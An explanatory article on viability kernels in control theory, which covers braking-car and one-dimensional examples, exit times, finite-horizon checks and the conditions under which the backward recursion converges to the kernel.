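# Viability kernels and the case for infinite-horizon safety criteria

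## What is a viability kernel?

The viability kernel of a controlled system is the set of states from which the system can stay within its constraints forever. The concept comes from viability theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that change over time under constraints. Roboticists use it to plan motion, ecologists use it to study sustainable harvests, and researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of a controller by rewards and penalties) use it to define a safe controller. It matters for safety because a system can be within its constraints now, and stay within them for some time, even when it can no longer avoid eventual failure.

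### A car that cannot stop in time

A car drives straight towards a wall 80 m away at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Full braking from 30 m/s takes 6 s at an average speed of 15 m/s, so the car needs 90 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from the start, it hits the wall after 4 s at 10 m/s. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 40 steps before the car touches anything.

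The same arithmetic works for any speed v and any maximum braking b. Stopping takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the stopping distance is v²/(2b). A car at least that far from the wall can avoid it by braking fully. A closer car will hit the wall whatever the driver does. To see why, let the margin be m = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall. Under full braking the margin stays constant, because the distance left and the distance needed shrink at the same rate. Under gentler braking the distance needed shrinks more slowly, so the margin falls, and it falls faster still if the car coasts or accelerates. The margin therefore never grows. The car in the example starts with a margin of −10 m, so until it hits the wall its stopping distance is at least 10 m and its speed is at least 10 m/s. At that speed or more, it covers the 80 m to the wall within 8 s.

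The viability kernel of the braking car is the set of all combinations of distance and speed with d ≥ v²/(2b). LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* derives the same parabola for a unit mass with a maximum force of 1, where the stopping distance is v²/2. It also gives a cruder example of a vehicle that cannot avoid a collision, a robotic vehicle 2 m from a large wall at 100 km/h. The braking-car example leaves out steering. LaValle points out that in two dimensions a robot can swerve around a small obstacle, which makes the calculation much harder.

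### The definition

Control theory has a standard vocabulary for problems of this kind. The *state* is the information that fixes how the system can evolve. For the car it is a pair of numbers, distance and speed. Distance alone would not do: 80 m is ample at 20 m/s, where the car needs only 40 m, and too little at 30 m/s. An *action* is what the controller chooses at a step, here a deceleration a of at most 5 m/s², with negative values for pressing the accelerator. A *policy* is a rule that picks actions from states, such as "brake fully whenever the wall is less than 100 m away". The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state:

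x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t)).

For the car, with steps of 0.1 s, the rule reads

d(t+1) = d(t) − 0.1·v(t) + 0.005·a(t)
v(t+1) = v(t) − 0.1·a(t)

until the car stops, after which the brakes can hold it still. One step of full braking takes it from 80 m and 30 m/s to 77.025 m and 29.5 m/s. The margin is −10 m before the step and −10 m after it.

The *constraint set*, written C, contains the states that violate no safety constraint now. For the car, these are all the states with some distance left to the wall, plus the state of standing still with the bumper against it. The remaining states form the *failure set*. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021), a study of penalties in reinforcement learning, treats the failure set as absorbing, which means that a system that enters it never leaves. This matches how people usually think about crashes, since a car that bounces back off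 the wall has still crashed.

With these terms the definition takes one line. *VBOC* (2023), which deals with keeping a robot arm within its limits, states it almost exactly so:

Viab(C) = { x(0) in C : there exist actions a(0), a(1), a(2), … such that x(t) is in C for every t = 0, 1, 2, … }

The sequence of actions never ends, so the criterion has an infinite *horizon*, the control theory term for the number of future steps a criterion covers.

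The kernel cuts the possible states into three regions. For the car at two different speeds they are:

| Region | Meaning | At 30 m/s | At 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | In the failure set | At the wall | At the wall |
| Unviable | In the constraint set, outside the kernel | Less than 90 m away | Less than 10 m away |
| Viable | In the kernel | 90 m away or more | 10 m away or more |

An *unviable state* (the middle row) violates no constraint, and the controller may still have actions that violate none at the next step, but every infinite sequence of actions leads into the failure set after a finite number of steps. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018), on the robustness of systems with natural dynamics, notes that a single action can avoid immediate failure and still lead to a state from which all paths fail. A controller can therefore obey the rule "never enter the failure set at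 the next step" until no permitted action remains. For this reason, Massiani and colleagues reject the rule as a definition of safety and use the viability kernel instead.

Whether a state is viable depends on the dynamics and the available actions as well as the constraints. If stronger brakes let the car decelerate at 6 m/s², its stopping distance from 30 m/s drops to 75 m. The state "80 m from the wall at 30 m/s" then belongs to the kernel, even though the constraint against hitting the wall hasn't changed.

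The definition also applies to systems in which nothing moves through space. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies it to a lake with farms beside it. One constraint protects the farmers' activity, and the other protects the lake from eutrophication, the overgrowth that follows when too many nutrients wash in. Some states satisfy both constraints but lie outside the kernel, because even under the most severe control, either the lake will turn eutrophic or the farming will become unsustainable. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) gives the practical reason for wanting the kernel in such cases, which is that a decision maker can use it to identify the starting points that can be kept acceptable forever.

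The kernel can also be defined without infinite sequences. If a state is viable, some infinite sequence of actions starting there keeps the system within C. After the first action, the rest of the sequence keeps the system within C from the new state, so that state is viable too. Every viable state therefore has at least one action that leads to another viable state. A set is called a *controlled invariant set* if every state in it has an action that keeps the system in the set. By choosing such an action at each step, the controller can keep the system there for ever. Every state in a controlled invariant set within C is viable, so the viability kernel is the largest such set. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) defines the kernel this way, as the maximal set of states from which some action keeps the system in the set.

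*VBOC* requires a sequence of actions, while Massiani and colleagues require a feedback controller, which is a policy. When the dynamics are deterministic, both requirements pick out the same states, since a policy can assign to each viable state an action that keeps the system in the kernel. The policy has many actions to choose from far from the kernel's edge, but may have only one at the edge. *Optimal Driving Under Traffic Signal Uncertainty* (2022) analyses a car that approaches a red light and must not enter the junction. The edge of its kernel is again the braking parabola, which the paper calls the "parabola of last resort" and on which the car must brake at its maximum rate.

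Membership of the kernel concerns only the avoidance of failure, so a viable system can still be useless. LaValle describes a car that has driven into a dead-end alley and cannot reverse. The car will never get anywhere, but its state does not count as one of inevitable collision, because the car can stop and stay still for ever.

### Some choice or every evolution

A controller can avoid failure from any viable state, but it won't necessarily do so. For example, a car 200 m from the wall at 30 m/s is well inside the kernel, but it crashes if the driver keeps accelerating.

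Viability theory also defines an *invariance kernel*, which contains the states from which every possible evolution of the system stays in the constraint set. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) builds its treatment on the contrast between states from which at least one evolution has a desired property and states from which all evolutions have it. The invariance kernel can be much smaller than the viability kernel. If the driver may press any pedal, the car's invariance kernel is empty, because even a parked car can accelerate into the wall. If the accelerator is disconnected and the road is level, the invariance kernel contains only the parked states, since a moving car might coast into the wall. The viability kernel is the same in both cases.

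The two kernels coincide when each state has exactly one possible evolution, which is what Aubin and colleagues mean by a deterministic system. Control engineers often call the braking car deterministic too, because its present state and the action determine its next state, but its two kernels differ because the driver has a choice. *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets, 2019) gives an example of a system without choice. A point circles the origin, and the constraint set is the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The kernel is the largest disc that fits in the square. A point that starts at (0.9, 0.9) is in the square, but its circular path has a radius of about 1.27, so it soon leaves.

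Real systems usually combine choice with interference. A *disturbance* is an influence that the controller does not choose, such as wind, noise or another agent. The robust version of the viability kernel, which Mitchell and colleagues call the discriminating kernel, contains the states from which the controller can keep the system in the constraint set against every allowed disturbance. With w for the disturbance, the dynamics become x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t), w(t)), and a state x(0) belongs to the robust kernel if

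there exists a policy such that, for every sequence of allowed disturbances, x(t) is in C for every t.

Mitchell and colleagues define their version over a finite time interval, and the infinite case drops the end point. The definition reduces to the viability kernel when there is no disturbance and to the invariance kernel when there is no controller.

Suppose the road may be wet, so that fully pressing the brake pedal decelerates the car at between 4 and 5 m/s². The controller must plan for 4 m/s², so the stopping distance it requires at 30 m/s rises from 90 m to 112.5 m. A car 100 m away at that speed can stop if the road turns out to be dry, so it lies in the viability kernel computed for a dry road but outside the robust kernel.

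The word "policy" matters more in the robust definition than it did before, because the controller may have to react to where the system is. Take a cart on a rail with three permitted positions, −1, 0 and 1. At each step the controller shifts the cart by −1, 0 or 1, then a gust pushes it one place to the left or right. Only the position after the gust has to be permitted. A policy that always shifts the cart back to 0 keeps it within the permitted positions forever, because the gust then leaves it at −1 or 1. No list of shifts fixed in advance can do this. After two steps, the gusts can leave the cart two places to either side of where the shifts alone would have put it. Those two extremes are four places apart, but the permitted positions span only two. The controller therefore has to observe the cart's position before each shift, though it doesn't need to know the next gust.

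How cautious the robust kernel is depends on which disturbances the modeller allows, however rare they are. If a single freak gust in the allowed set could push the system out of the safe region from a given state, that state is outside the kernel. A large enough set of allowed disturbances can therefore leave the kernel empty. If the set is too small, the guarantee doesn't cover some of the disturbances the real system may face.

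### Where the idea came from

In 1942, Mitio Nagumo proved what Aubin (1991), in *Viability Theory*, counts as the first viability theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that a system can stay in a closed set if its velocity at every point on the edge points inwards or along the edge.

The robust problem came from control engineering. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) asked when a controller can keep a system in a "target tube", a prescribed set of states for each time step. The simplest tube is a constraint set that stays the same at every step. They assumed only that each disturbance lies in a known bounded set and required the controller to succeed against the worst combination, whereas the usual approach at the time treated disturbances as random and aimed for good results on average. They described the problem as a game in which the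 controller and "Nature" take turns, each knowing all earlier moves. From some starting states, the controller can keep the whole path in the tube, and from all others, Nature can force at least part of the path out of it. They had in mind uses such as spacecraft re-entry and chemical processes that must avoid a critical region. Their tubes had a fixed number of steps, so they did not yet require the system to stay safe forever.

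Aubin and colleagues date viability theory proper to a 1976 attempt to express mathematically the title of *Chance and Necessity*, a book by the biologist Jacques Monod. They represented chance with a differential inclusion, which assigns each state a set of possible velocities instead of the single velocity given by an ordinary differential equation, and necessity with the requirement that the state always remain in a given set. The motivating cases were economies under scarcity, organisms that must hold their internal conditions steady, and ecosystems. *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1995) traces the kernel to a paper by Aubin for a 1985 meeting in honour of the mathematician Ky Fan. Aubin's 1991 book gathered the theory together. It also describes the kernel using the *exit time*, the time at which a system first leaves the constraint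 set. The kernel consists of the states whose exit time is infinite under the evolution that delays exit longest.

### Other names for the same set

The viability kernel has many names because several fields arrived at the concept separately. Control theorists call it the maximal controlled invariant set or the maximal safe set. Roboticists usually start with the opposite region, the *inevitable collision states*, from which a robot will collide whatever path it takes. LaValle calls this the "region of inevitable collision". *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* (Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari, 2015) notes that the viability kernel is the complement of that region when the constraint is to avoid collisions, and uses this to apply algorithms from viability theory to mobile robots. In reachability analysis, the study of which states can lead to which others, *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid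 Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) identifies the kernel's complement with the backward reachable set of the failure set, meaning here the states from which the system ends in failure whatever the controller does.

These terms differ slightly in meaning. Massiani and colleagues use "unviability kernel" for everything outside the viability kernel, so it includes the states that have already failed as well as the unviable ones.

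The phrase "safe set" causes more serious confusion, because authors use it for two different sets. Turriff and Broucke (2009), in *A Method to Construct Viability Kernels for Nonlinear Control Systems*, call the constraint set the safe set and look for the viability kernel inside it. Massiani and colleagues call the kernel the largest safe set. The car 80 m from the wall at 30 m/s is in the safe set under the first usage but not the second.

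## Why can it take many steps for an unavoidable failure to happen?

A system in an unviable state is certain to fail, but the failure may be many steps away. The *exit time* is the number of steps until the system first leaves the constraint set, and it depends on the policy. At ten steps per second, the car 80 m from the wall and moving at 30 m/s has an exit time of 40 steps if the driver brakes fully and 27 if the driver coasts.

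The *best exit time* of a state is the exit time under the policy that delays exit longest. It is infinite for viable states and finite for unviable ones. Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, proves for a broad class of continuous-time systems that some evolution attains the longest exit time. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions*, call a state "k-irrecoverable" if the system will fail within k steps whatever the controller does. The smallest such k is the best exit time.

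A check that looks N steps ahead can only determine whether the best exit time is greater than N. The states that pass form the *N-step viable set*, K_N, from which some choice of actions keeps the system in the constraint set for the next N steps. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* calls this set the "viability kernel until time k". Some unviable states pass the check, and raising N doesn't always exclude them all, because the best exit time is finite for each unviable state but may have no upper bound across all of them.

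### A system with one number for its state

The simplest system that shows this has a single number x as its state and follows the rule

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t).

The constraint requires x to stay between −10 and 10. The factor a is greater than 1, so x moves away from zero unless the controller pushes it back with the action u. In the first example, a = 2 and the controller can choose any u between −1 and 1.

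From any state between −1 and 1, the controller can choose u = −x. The next state is 2x − x = x, so the system stays where it is for ever. From a state above 1, the strongest push towards zero is u = −1, which gives 2x − 1 as the next state. The excess over 1 doubles, from x − 1 to 2x − 2, and any weaker push leaves a larger excess. The same holds below −1 by symmetry, so the viability kernel is |x| ≤ 1.

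An excess of e grows to at least 2^N·e after N steps. The system can survive those N steps only if 1 + 2^N·e is at most 10, which gives

K_N = { x : |x| ≤ 1 + 9/2^N }.

Suppose the system starts at 1.001 and the controller always pushes as hard as it can. The next states are 1.002, 1.004 and 1.008. After nine steps the state is only 1.512, but it reaches 9.192 at step 13 and 17.384 at step 14, which is the first violation. Starting at 1.0001 delays the first violation to step 17, and starting at 1.00001 delays it to step 20. Each time the start moves ten times closer to the kernel, the violation comes three or four steps later. A start outside the kernel can be arbitrarily close to it, so no single upper bound on the best exit time holds for all such starts.

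Now take a = 1.01 and let u range only from −0.01 to 0.01. The kernel is still |x| ≤ 1, because holding the state still at x now takes a push of only 0.01·x. Outside the kernel, however, the excess grows by just 1% a step under the best policy, and the N-step viable set is

K_N = { x : |x| ≤ 1 + 9/1.01^N }.

The two systems have the same constraint set and the same kernel, but a finite check gives very different results:

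| Steps checked (N) | Largest x accepted, a = 2 | Largest x accepted, a = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 9.91 |
| 10 | 1.009 | 9.15 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 4.33 |
| 453 | 1.000 | 1.10 |

With a = 2, a ten-step check wrongly accepts about one in a thousand of the unviable states, weighting them equally along the line. With a = 1.01, it wrongly accepts about nine in ten. At this value of a, the check needs 453 steps to bring the limit down to 1.1, and the best policy starting from 1.001 can delay the first violation until step 916.

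Long delays can also make the edge of the kernel hard to detect for a learning system that scores states by how long it can survive from them. Tan and colleagues analyse a learner that earns one point per step until failure, with a discount factor that shrinks the value of later points. At a discount factor of 0.99, a viable state is worth 100 points. When a = 2, the state 1.001 is worth about 13 points, so it is easy to distinguish from a viable state. When a = 1.01, it is worth 99.99 points, and a small error in the learned score is enough to hide the difference.

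### Steps and seconds

The two versions can describe the same physical system. Suppose x changes continuously at the rate

dx/dt = c·(x + w),

where the controller chooses w between −1 and 1, and c is 0.693 per second (the natural logarithm of 2). Under the strongest push, any excess over 1 doubles every second. If the controller updates w once a second and holds it fixed in between, the step-by-step rule is the one with a = 2. If it updates w about every 0.0144 s, the rule is the one with a = 1.01.

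In both cases, a start at 1.001 leads to a violation after about 13.1 s. This takes 14 steps with the slower controller and 916 with the faster one, which acts about 70 times as often. A ten-step check covers 10 s with the slower controller and about 0.14 s with the faster one. Likewise, if the braking car's controller acts a hundred times a second instead of ten, the crash still comes after 4 s, but at step 400 instead of step 40.

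A horizon measured in steps therefore means little unless we know how long a step lasts. In the running models of *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, a step is a whole stride, from the top of one flight phase to the top of the next, and the controller chooses the leg angle once per stride. Except in some unusual cases, a choice that avoids a fall on the next stride in these models also leads to a viable state. If the controller instead acted hundreds of times per stride, it would need to look hundreds of steps ahead to cover the same motion.

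### Leaving the kernel and leaving the constraint set

The best exit time assumes that the controller delays failure as long as possible. An actual policy may fail much sooner, and may fail even from a viable state. In that case, the time to failure is the time the system spends inside the kernel plus the time between leaving the kernel and breaking the constraint.

With a = 1.01 again, a state that starts at 0.5 grows by 1% a step if the controller does nothing (u = 0). It passes 1 at step 70, leaving the kernel, and passes 10 at step 302, leaving the constraint set. For the 232 steps in between, no action can prevent failure, but an alarm that sounds when the constraint is violated does not sound.

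There is no visible warning before the last chance to intervene passes. At step 69 the state is about 0.993, and a controller that takes over then can hold it there forever. At step 70 the state is about 1.003, and a controller that takes over then can't prevent the violation. Pushing as hard as it can only delays the violation from step 302 to step 863.

Once the system has left the kernel, it can't get back in without failing first. If an action led from an unviable state to a viable one, the system could take that action and then stay within its constraints forever, so the first state would have been viable. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a study of robust safety in reinforcement learning, makes the same point about systems that can recover from failure, which can return to the kernel only after reaching a failure state.

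Massiani and colleagues note that a system can stay in the kernel for an arbitrarily long time and still fail within finite time once it leaves. In the example, moving the start from 0.5 to 0.005 delays the system's exit from the kernel from step 70 to step 533, while the time from exit to failure hardly changes, at 231 steps. Someone who watched only the first 500 steps would see the system stay well within its constraints, even though its policy is certain to fail.

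*Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) models agents that die when they cross a boundary. For a fixed policy, it calls a starting state "asymptotically viable" if the agent never dies and "transiently viable" if the agent dies at some finite time. Under the policy of doing nothing, only x = 0 is asymptotically viable. Every other state between −1 and 1 is transiently viable, even though a better policy could keep a system that starts there safe for ever.

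### What causes the delay

In many physical systems, the cause is momentum combined with limited control, as with the braking car. A steady force can have the same effect. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a car on a slope whose motor is too weak to drive back up, so the car rolls towards a crash whatever the controller does. In a simpler example by Massiani and colleagues, a robot drives off the edge of a shelf. It breaks only when it hits the floor, but nothing it does as it falls can prevent that.

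In the one-number system, an unavoidable failure can take many steps because the instability is slow, with a small deviation growing in proportion to its size. Walking robots are unstable in a similar way. Engineers often model such a robot as an inverted pendulum, a mass on top of a weightless leg. *Capturability-Aware Footstep Planning in Cluttered Environments* (2026) splits the pendulum's motion into one component that dies away and another that grows. The robot controls the growing component by choosing where to put its foot, but the length of its legs limits where it can step. If the component becomes too large, no foothold within reach will stop the robot from falling, though it may take several more steps first.

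A third cause is the depletion of a stock. For example, a robot might use one unit of charge for each metre it travels and 0.1 units for each step it stands still. If it is 50 m from its charger with 40 units left, it can't reach the charger, but it can stand still for 400 steps before its battery runs out. Standing still delays failure the longest, but to prevent failure the robot needed to drive to the charger while it still had at least 50 units. *Energy-Constrained Resilient Multi-Robot Coverage Control* (2025) uses a controller that calculates the energy a robot would need for the fastest route to the charging station, and interrupts the robot's mission while its battery still holds that much.

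A system with discrete states can have dead ends without any of these causes. A region is a dead end if every path out of it leads to failure, and some of those paths may be long. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a grid called Life-Gate, in which an agent looks for a "life gate" and tries to avoid "death gates". Once the agent enters a dead-end region, it will reach a death gate whatever actions it chooses, but only after a random number of steps.

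Fatemi and colleagues then looked for dead ends in the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and trained two neural networks. One estimated the lowest probability of death that later treatment could still achieve, and the other estimated whether recovery was still possible. They flagged a patient when these estimates crossed set thresholds. Among patients excluded from training, the method classified 2.7% of those who died as being in a dead end up to 48 hours, or 12 steps, before the recorded death. The false positive rate was 0.2%. In the last eight hours, 13.9% of those who died had a red flag throughout. Most of them had not arrived in that condition, since 89.3% had no flag in their first eight hours of care.

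These figures suggest, but don't establish, that the patients were beyond help. Only 282 patients in the test group died, so 2.7% is a handful of people. The networks learned from treatments that doctors had given, and such records can't show that an untried treatment would have failed. Fatemi and colleagues warn that a red flag is not an exact mathematical dead end and that nobody should use one to withhold treatment.

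### Is there a longest delay?

Some safety guarantees for learning systems need a single bound on how long an unavoidable failure can take. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) assume that every unviable state leads to failure within some fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that this rules out states from which failure is inevitable but takes arbitrarily long. Tan and colleagues make the same assumption and expect it to hold for systems with reasonably strong controls. Massiani and colleagues assume an upper limit on the time to failure. The one-number system violates all three assumptions, because for any bound, some state just outside the kernel survives longer.

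Momentum, by contrast, can delay an unavoidable failure only for a limited time. For the car, that limit is the time it needs to stop, as Thomas and colleagues point out. At 30 m/s, the kernel begins 90 m from the wall, and a car that brakes fully from 89.99 m hits the wall after 5.94 s. Starting closer to the edge of the kernel can't raise this above 6 s. A battery also limits the delay, to its full charge divided by the lowest rate at which the robot can use it.

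Unbounded delays occur only close to the kernel, at least in the class of systems that Aubin studies. Any closed and bounded set of states that doesn't touch the kernel has a longest exit time. In the one-number system, every state at least 0.1 outside the kernel fails within 7 steps when a = 2 and within 453 when a = 1.01. Aubin also proves that if the constraint set is closed and bounded and its kernel is empty, a single bound on the exit time holds for the whole set. A step-by-step example is the rule x(t+1) = x(t) + 1, again with x between −10 and 10. Even the start that lasts longest, x = −10, leads to a violation at step 21.

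A bound also exists whenever a deterministic system has finitely many states. If the system started in an unviable state and stayed in the constraint set for more steps than there are unviable states, it would have to visit one of them twice. It could then repeat that loop forever, which would make the state viable. Massiani and colleagues use this in a simulation of a satellite. Their smooth model of its orbit has no common bound, but the grid of 401 by 301 states that replaces it does, because the grid leaves out the states closest to the kernel. In the one-number system with a = 2, rounding to two decimal places makes 1.01 the nearest unviable state above the kernel, and the system lasts only 10 steps from there.

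Arbitrarily long delays may in some cases be a flaw in the model. Massiani and colleagues discuss the *N-step capture region* of a walking robot, the footholds from which it can come to a standstill within N steps. In the pendulum model this region reaches as far as

d_N = L·(r + r² + … + r^N),

where L is the longest possible step and r is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the robot takes longer to swing its leg. If r is ½, the region reaches 0.5 L for one step, 0.75 L for two and 0.875 L for three, and it approaches L without ever getting there. The model therefore implies that some robots need arbitrarily many steps to stop, and that others can take arbitrarily many steps before an unavoidable fall. Massiani and colleagues don't believe this of real walking. They cite numerical studies of the same and similar models in which a walker that can avoid falling can always stop within two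 steps.

They argue that the model is still good for control, because a controller normally keeps the robot well away from the edge of the kernel, where the error matters. The model is much less reliable for predicting when a robot that can no longer avoid falling will hit the ground. Their other example is a honeybee coming in to land. The bee keeps its speed proportional to its distance from the surface, so in theory it never arrives. Real bees land because their outstretched legs touch the surface first.

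## If a check looks further and further ahead, does it find the viability kernel?

If a system has finitely many states, a long enough check finds the kernel exactly. With infinitely many states, the set of states that pass usually shrinks toward the kernel as the check gets longer, but in some systems a state can pass every finite check and still be certain to fail eventually. Ruling this out requires conditions on the constraint set, the actions and the dynamics.

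### Working backwards

An N-step check could try every sequence of N actions. With 10 actions and 20 steps that makes 10²⁰ sequences, so it is usually better to work backwards. For any set of states K, the *controlled predecessor* Pre(K) contains the states from which some action leads into K at the next step:

Pre(K) = { x : there is an action a such that f(x, a) is in K }.

The calculation starts with the constraint set C and in each round removes the states that have no action leading to a state that is still there:

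K_0 = C
K_(k+1) = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k).

These are the N-step viable sets of the previous section. K_0 contains the states that violate no constraint now. From a state in K_1, some action leads to a state in K_0, so the system can go one step without a violation. From a state in K_2, some action leads to a state in K_1, so the system can go two steps, and so on. The robust version changes only Pre(K), which then requires a single action that leads into K under every possible disturbance.

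Each round can only remove states, so each set lies inside the one before. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the second line can therefore also be written as K_(k+1) = C ∩ Pre(K_k). If a state in C has an action leading into K_k, that action also leads into all the earlier, larger sets, so no earlier round can have removed the state.

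Each of these sets contains the viability kernel. The kernel lies inside K_0 by definition. Suppose it lies inside K_k. Each viable state has an action that leads to another viable state, which is also in K_k, so the next round removes no viable state. By induction, no round removes one. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) uses the same induction to show that no round removes a state from any controlled invariant set within the constraints.

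The only mistake an exact finite check can make is to accept an unviable state. If it rejects a state, no sequence of N actions keeps the system within its constraints, so no infinite sequence does either.

This holds only if each round is calculated without error. Wang and Zhang, who estimate the sets from recorded data, point out that a later round can still remove an unviable state that was wrongly kept, but a viable state that was wrongly removed never comes back. Its loss can also lead to the removal of other viable states that relied on it.

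### An example with four states

Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D, that violate no constraint. From A the controller can stay at A or go to B. From B the only move is to C, from C the only move is to D, and from D the only move is to failure.

| Round | Removed | Reason | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | D | Its only move is to failure | A, B, C |
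| 2 | C | Its only move is to D | A, B |
| 3 | B | Its only move is to C | A |
| 4 | None | A can stay at A | A |

The calculation reaches the kernel, {A}, in three rounds. A state's best exit time equals the number of the round that removes it: D fails after one step, C after two and B after three.

A search that looks for any safe continuation can also return a plan that leaves the kernel, even when the check is correct to accept the starting state. From A, which is viable, a three-step search may return "stay, stay, stay", but it may also return "go to B, then C, then D", which violates no constraint for three steps. A controller that follows the second plan leaves the kernel with its first move.

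### Why the calculation stops when there are finitely many states

Suppose the constraint set has n states. If a round removes no states, then K_(k+1) = K_k, so every later round starts from the same set and also removes none. Each round before that removes at least one state, so the sets stop shrinking after at most n rounds.

The set that remains is the kernel. Each of its states has an action that leads back into the set, since otherwise another round would remove that state. The set is therefore controlled invariant, so all its states are viable. It also contains every viable state, because no round removes a viable state.

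Rounds remove only unviable states, so the number of rounds needed is at most the number of unviable states. The same limit applies to the best exit time. The four-state example needs all three rounds that this limit allows, because its unviable states form a single chain. When many states fail equally soon, each round removes many at once, and the calculation ends much earlier.

The proof also shows that if two successive sets are equal, they are the kernel and the computation can stop. *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* (2017) proves for polynomial systems without a controller that a set in the sequence is the final answer exactly when the next set equals it. The same argument works with a controller and doesn't require a finite number of states.

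Two successive sets can be nearly equal while both are still much larger than the kernel. In the slow version of the one-number system (a = 1.01), the first round lowers the limit on |x| by less than 1%, although the kernel's limit is 1. Wang and Zhang's learning algorithm stops when the share of test states it accepts has almost stopped falling, so it could stop too early on a system whose sets shrink slowly.

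### Infinitely many states

In the one-number system the calculation never stops. Each round divides the excess over 1 by a, and the result is never zero. No finite check finds the kernel exactly, but a state belongs to the kernel if and only if it passes all of them. In symbols, the kernel is the intersection K_0 ∩ K_1 ∩ K_2 ∩ …

The intersection equals the kernel whenever three conditions hold:

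- The constraint set is *closed*, which means that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its states.
- The set of actions is *compact*. For actions described by a list of numbers, this means closed and bounded. Every infinite sequence of actions then has a subsequence that converges to an action the controller can take.
- The dynamics f are continuous, so that small changes in the state and action make only small changes in the next state.

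The kernel lies inside the intersection because it lies inside every K_k. It is harder to show that every state in the intersection is viable.

The proof first shows by induction that each K_k is closed. Suppose K_k is closed and a sequence of states in K_(k+1) converges to a state x. Each state in the sequence has an action leading into K_k. By compactness, some subsequence of these actions converges to an action a. By continuity, the next states along that subsequence converge to f(x, a), which is in K_k because K_k is closed. The limit x is also in K_k, since all the states in the sequence are. So x belongs to K_(k+1), which is therefore closed.

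Suppose a state x passes every finite check, and for each k let A_k be the set of actions that lead from x into K_k. These sets are nonempty and compact, and each lies inside the one before. Nested nonempty compact sets always have a point in common. For example, the intervals [0, 1], [0, ½], [0, ⅓], … all contain 0, but if 0 is removed from each, they are no longer compact and have no point in common. So some action a* belongs to every A_k, and it leads to a state that again passes every finite check. The controller can keep the system within its constraints forever by choosing such an action at every step.

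The second half of the proof goes from "for every horizon there is an action that works" to "there is an action that works for every horizon", and compactness makes this step valid. The step isn't needed when the controller has no choice of action. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) treats such systems, which are driven by disturbances alone. A state stays in the calculation only if all its possible next states do. If all of those next states lie in every K_k, they also lie in the intersection, so the proof doesn't need compactness.

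Bertsekas proved the classical version of the theorem in 1972, a year after his work with Rhodes on target tubes of fixed length. The theorem allows for disturbances. For each round k, take all pairs of a state and an action that keeps the system in K_k. From some round on, the set of these pairs must be compact and not empty. If the sets never become empty, this condition holds when the constraint set and the action set are closed and bounded and the next state is a continuous function of state and action, plus a disturbance. If that function adds the action to a linear function of the state, the action set only needs to be closed, because a very large action would take the system out of a bounded constraint set anyway.

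Under this condition, Bertsekas also proved that the kernel isn't empty and that for any margin, however small, there is a horizon beyond which the check accepts only states within that margin of the kernel. The theorem gives no way to calculate this horizon.

Later versions state the conditions differently. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case*, credit the recursion to Aubin's book and leave out actions. They assign each state a closed set of possible next states and require, roughly, that a small change in the state never adds next states far from those already possible. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) proves convergence on compact constraint sets for a controller that switches a system between modes.

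### A state that passes every check and still fails

Suppose a system starts at a root state and its controller has to choose one of infinitely many corridors. Corridor 1 lasts one step, corridor 2 lasts two steps, and so on. Each corridor ends in failure, and the system can't turn back.

The root passes every finite check. For a 10-step check, the controller can enter corridor 10, and for a million-step check, it can enter corridor 1,000,000. But every corridor has finite length, so the system eventually fails whichever one the controller enters, and the kernel is empty.

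The calculation eventually removes every position inside the corridors. It never removes the root, because after any number of rounds some corridors are still long enough to keep it in the set. The intersection of all the sets therefore contains only the root. To remove the root, the calculation must start again from that intersection. The root is then removed because no action leads from it back to itself.

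The action set in this example isn't compact, because the sequence of actions 1, 2, 3, … grows without bound and has no subsequence that converges to an available action. The root would fail a check of 1,001 steps if corridor lengths were capped at 1,000, and it would be viable if an endless corridor were added. In the example as it stands, a planner that kept extending its horizon would never find a first move it could keep.

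The same thing can happen with bounded actions. A robot at one end of a 1 m platform picks a speed between 0 and 1 m per step and can't change it afterwards. At 0.01 m per step it reaches the far edge after 100 steps, and at 0.0001 m per step after 10,000. It can also pick zero and stay on the platform forever, so its starting state is viable.

Several changes would prevent the robot from standing still, and each breaks a different condition of the theorem. If the motor accepts only speeds above zero, the action set is no longer closed. If a safety rule forbids the robot to stand still on the platform, the constraint set is no longer closed, since it contains states with speeds of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, but not the zero-speed state they approach. If a command of exactly zero makes the motor lurch and throw the robot off, the dynamics are no longer continuous. In each case the robot can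 survive any given number of steps by going slowly enough, so it passes every finite check even though it is certain to fall eventually.

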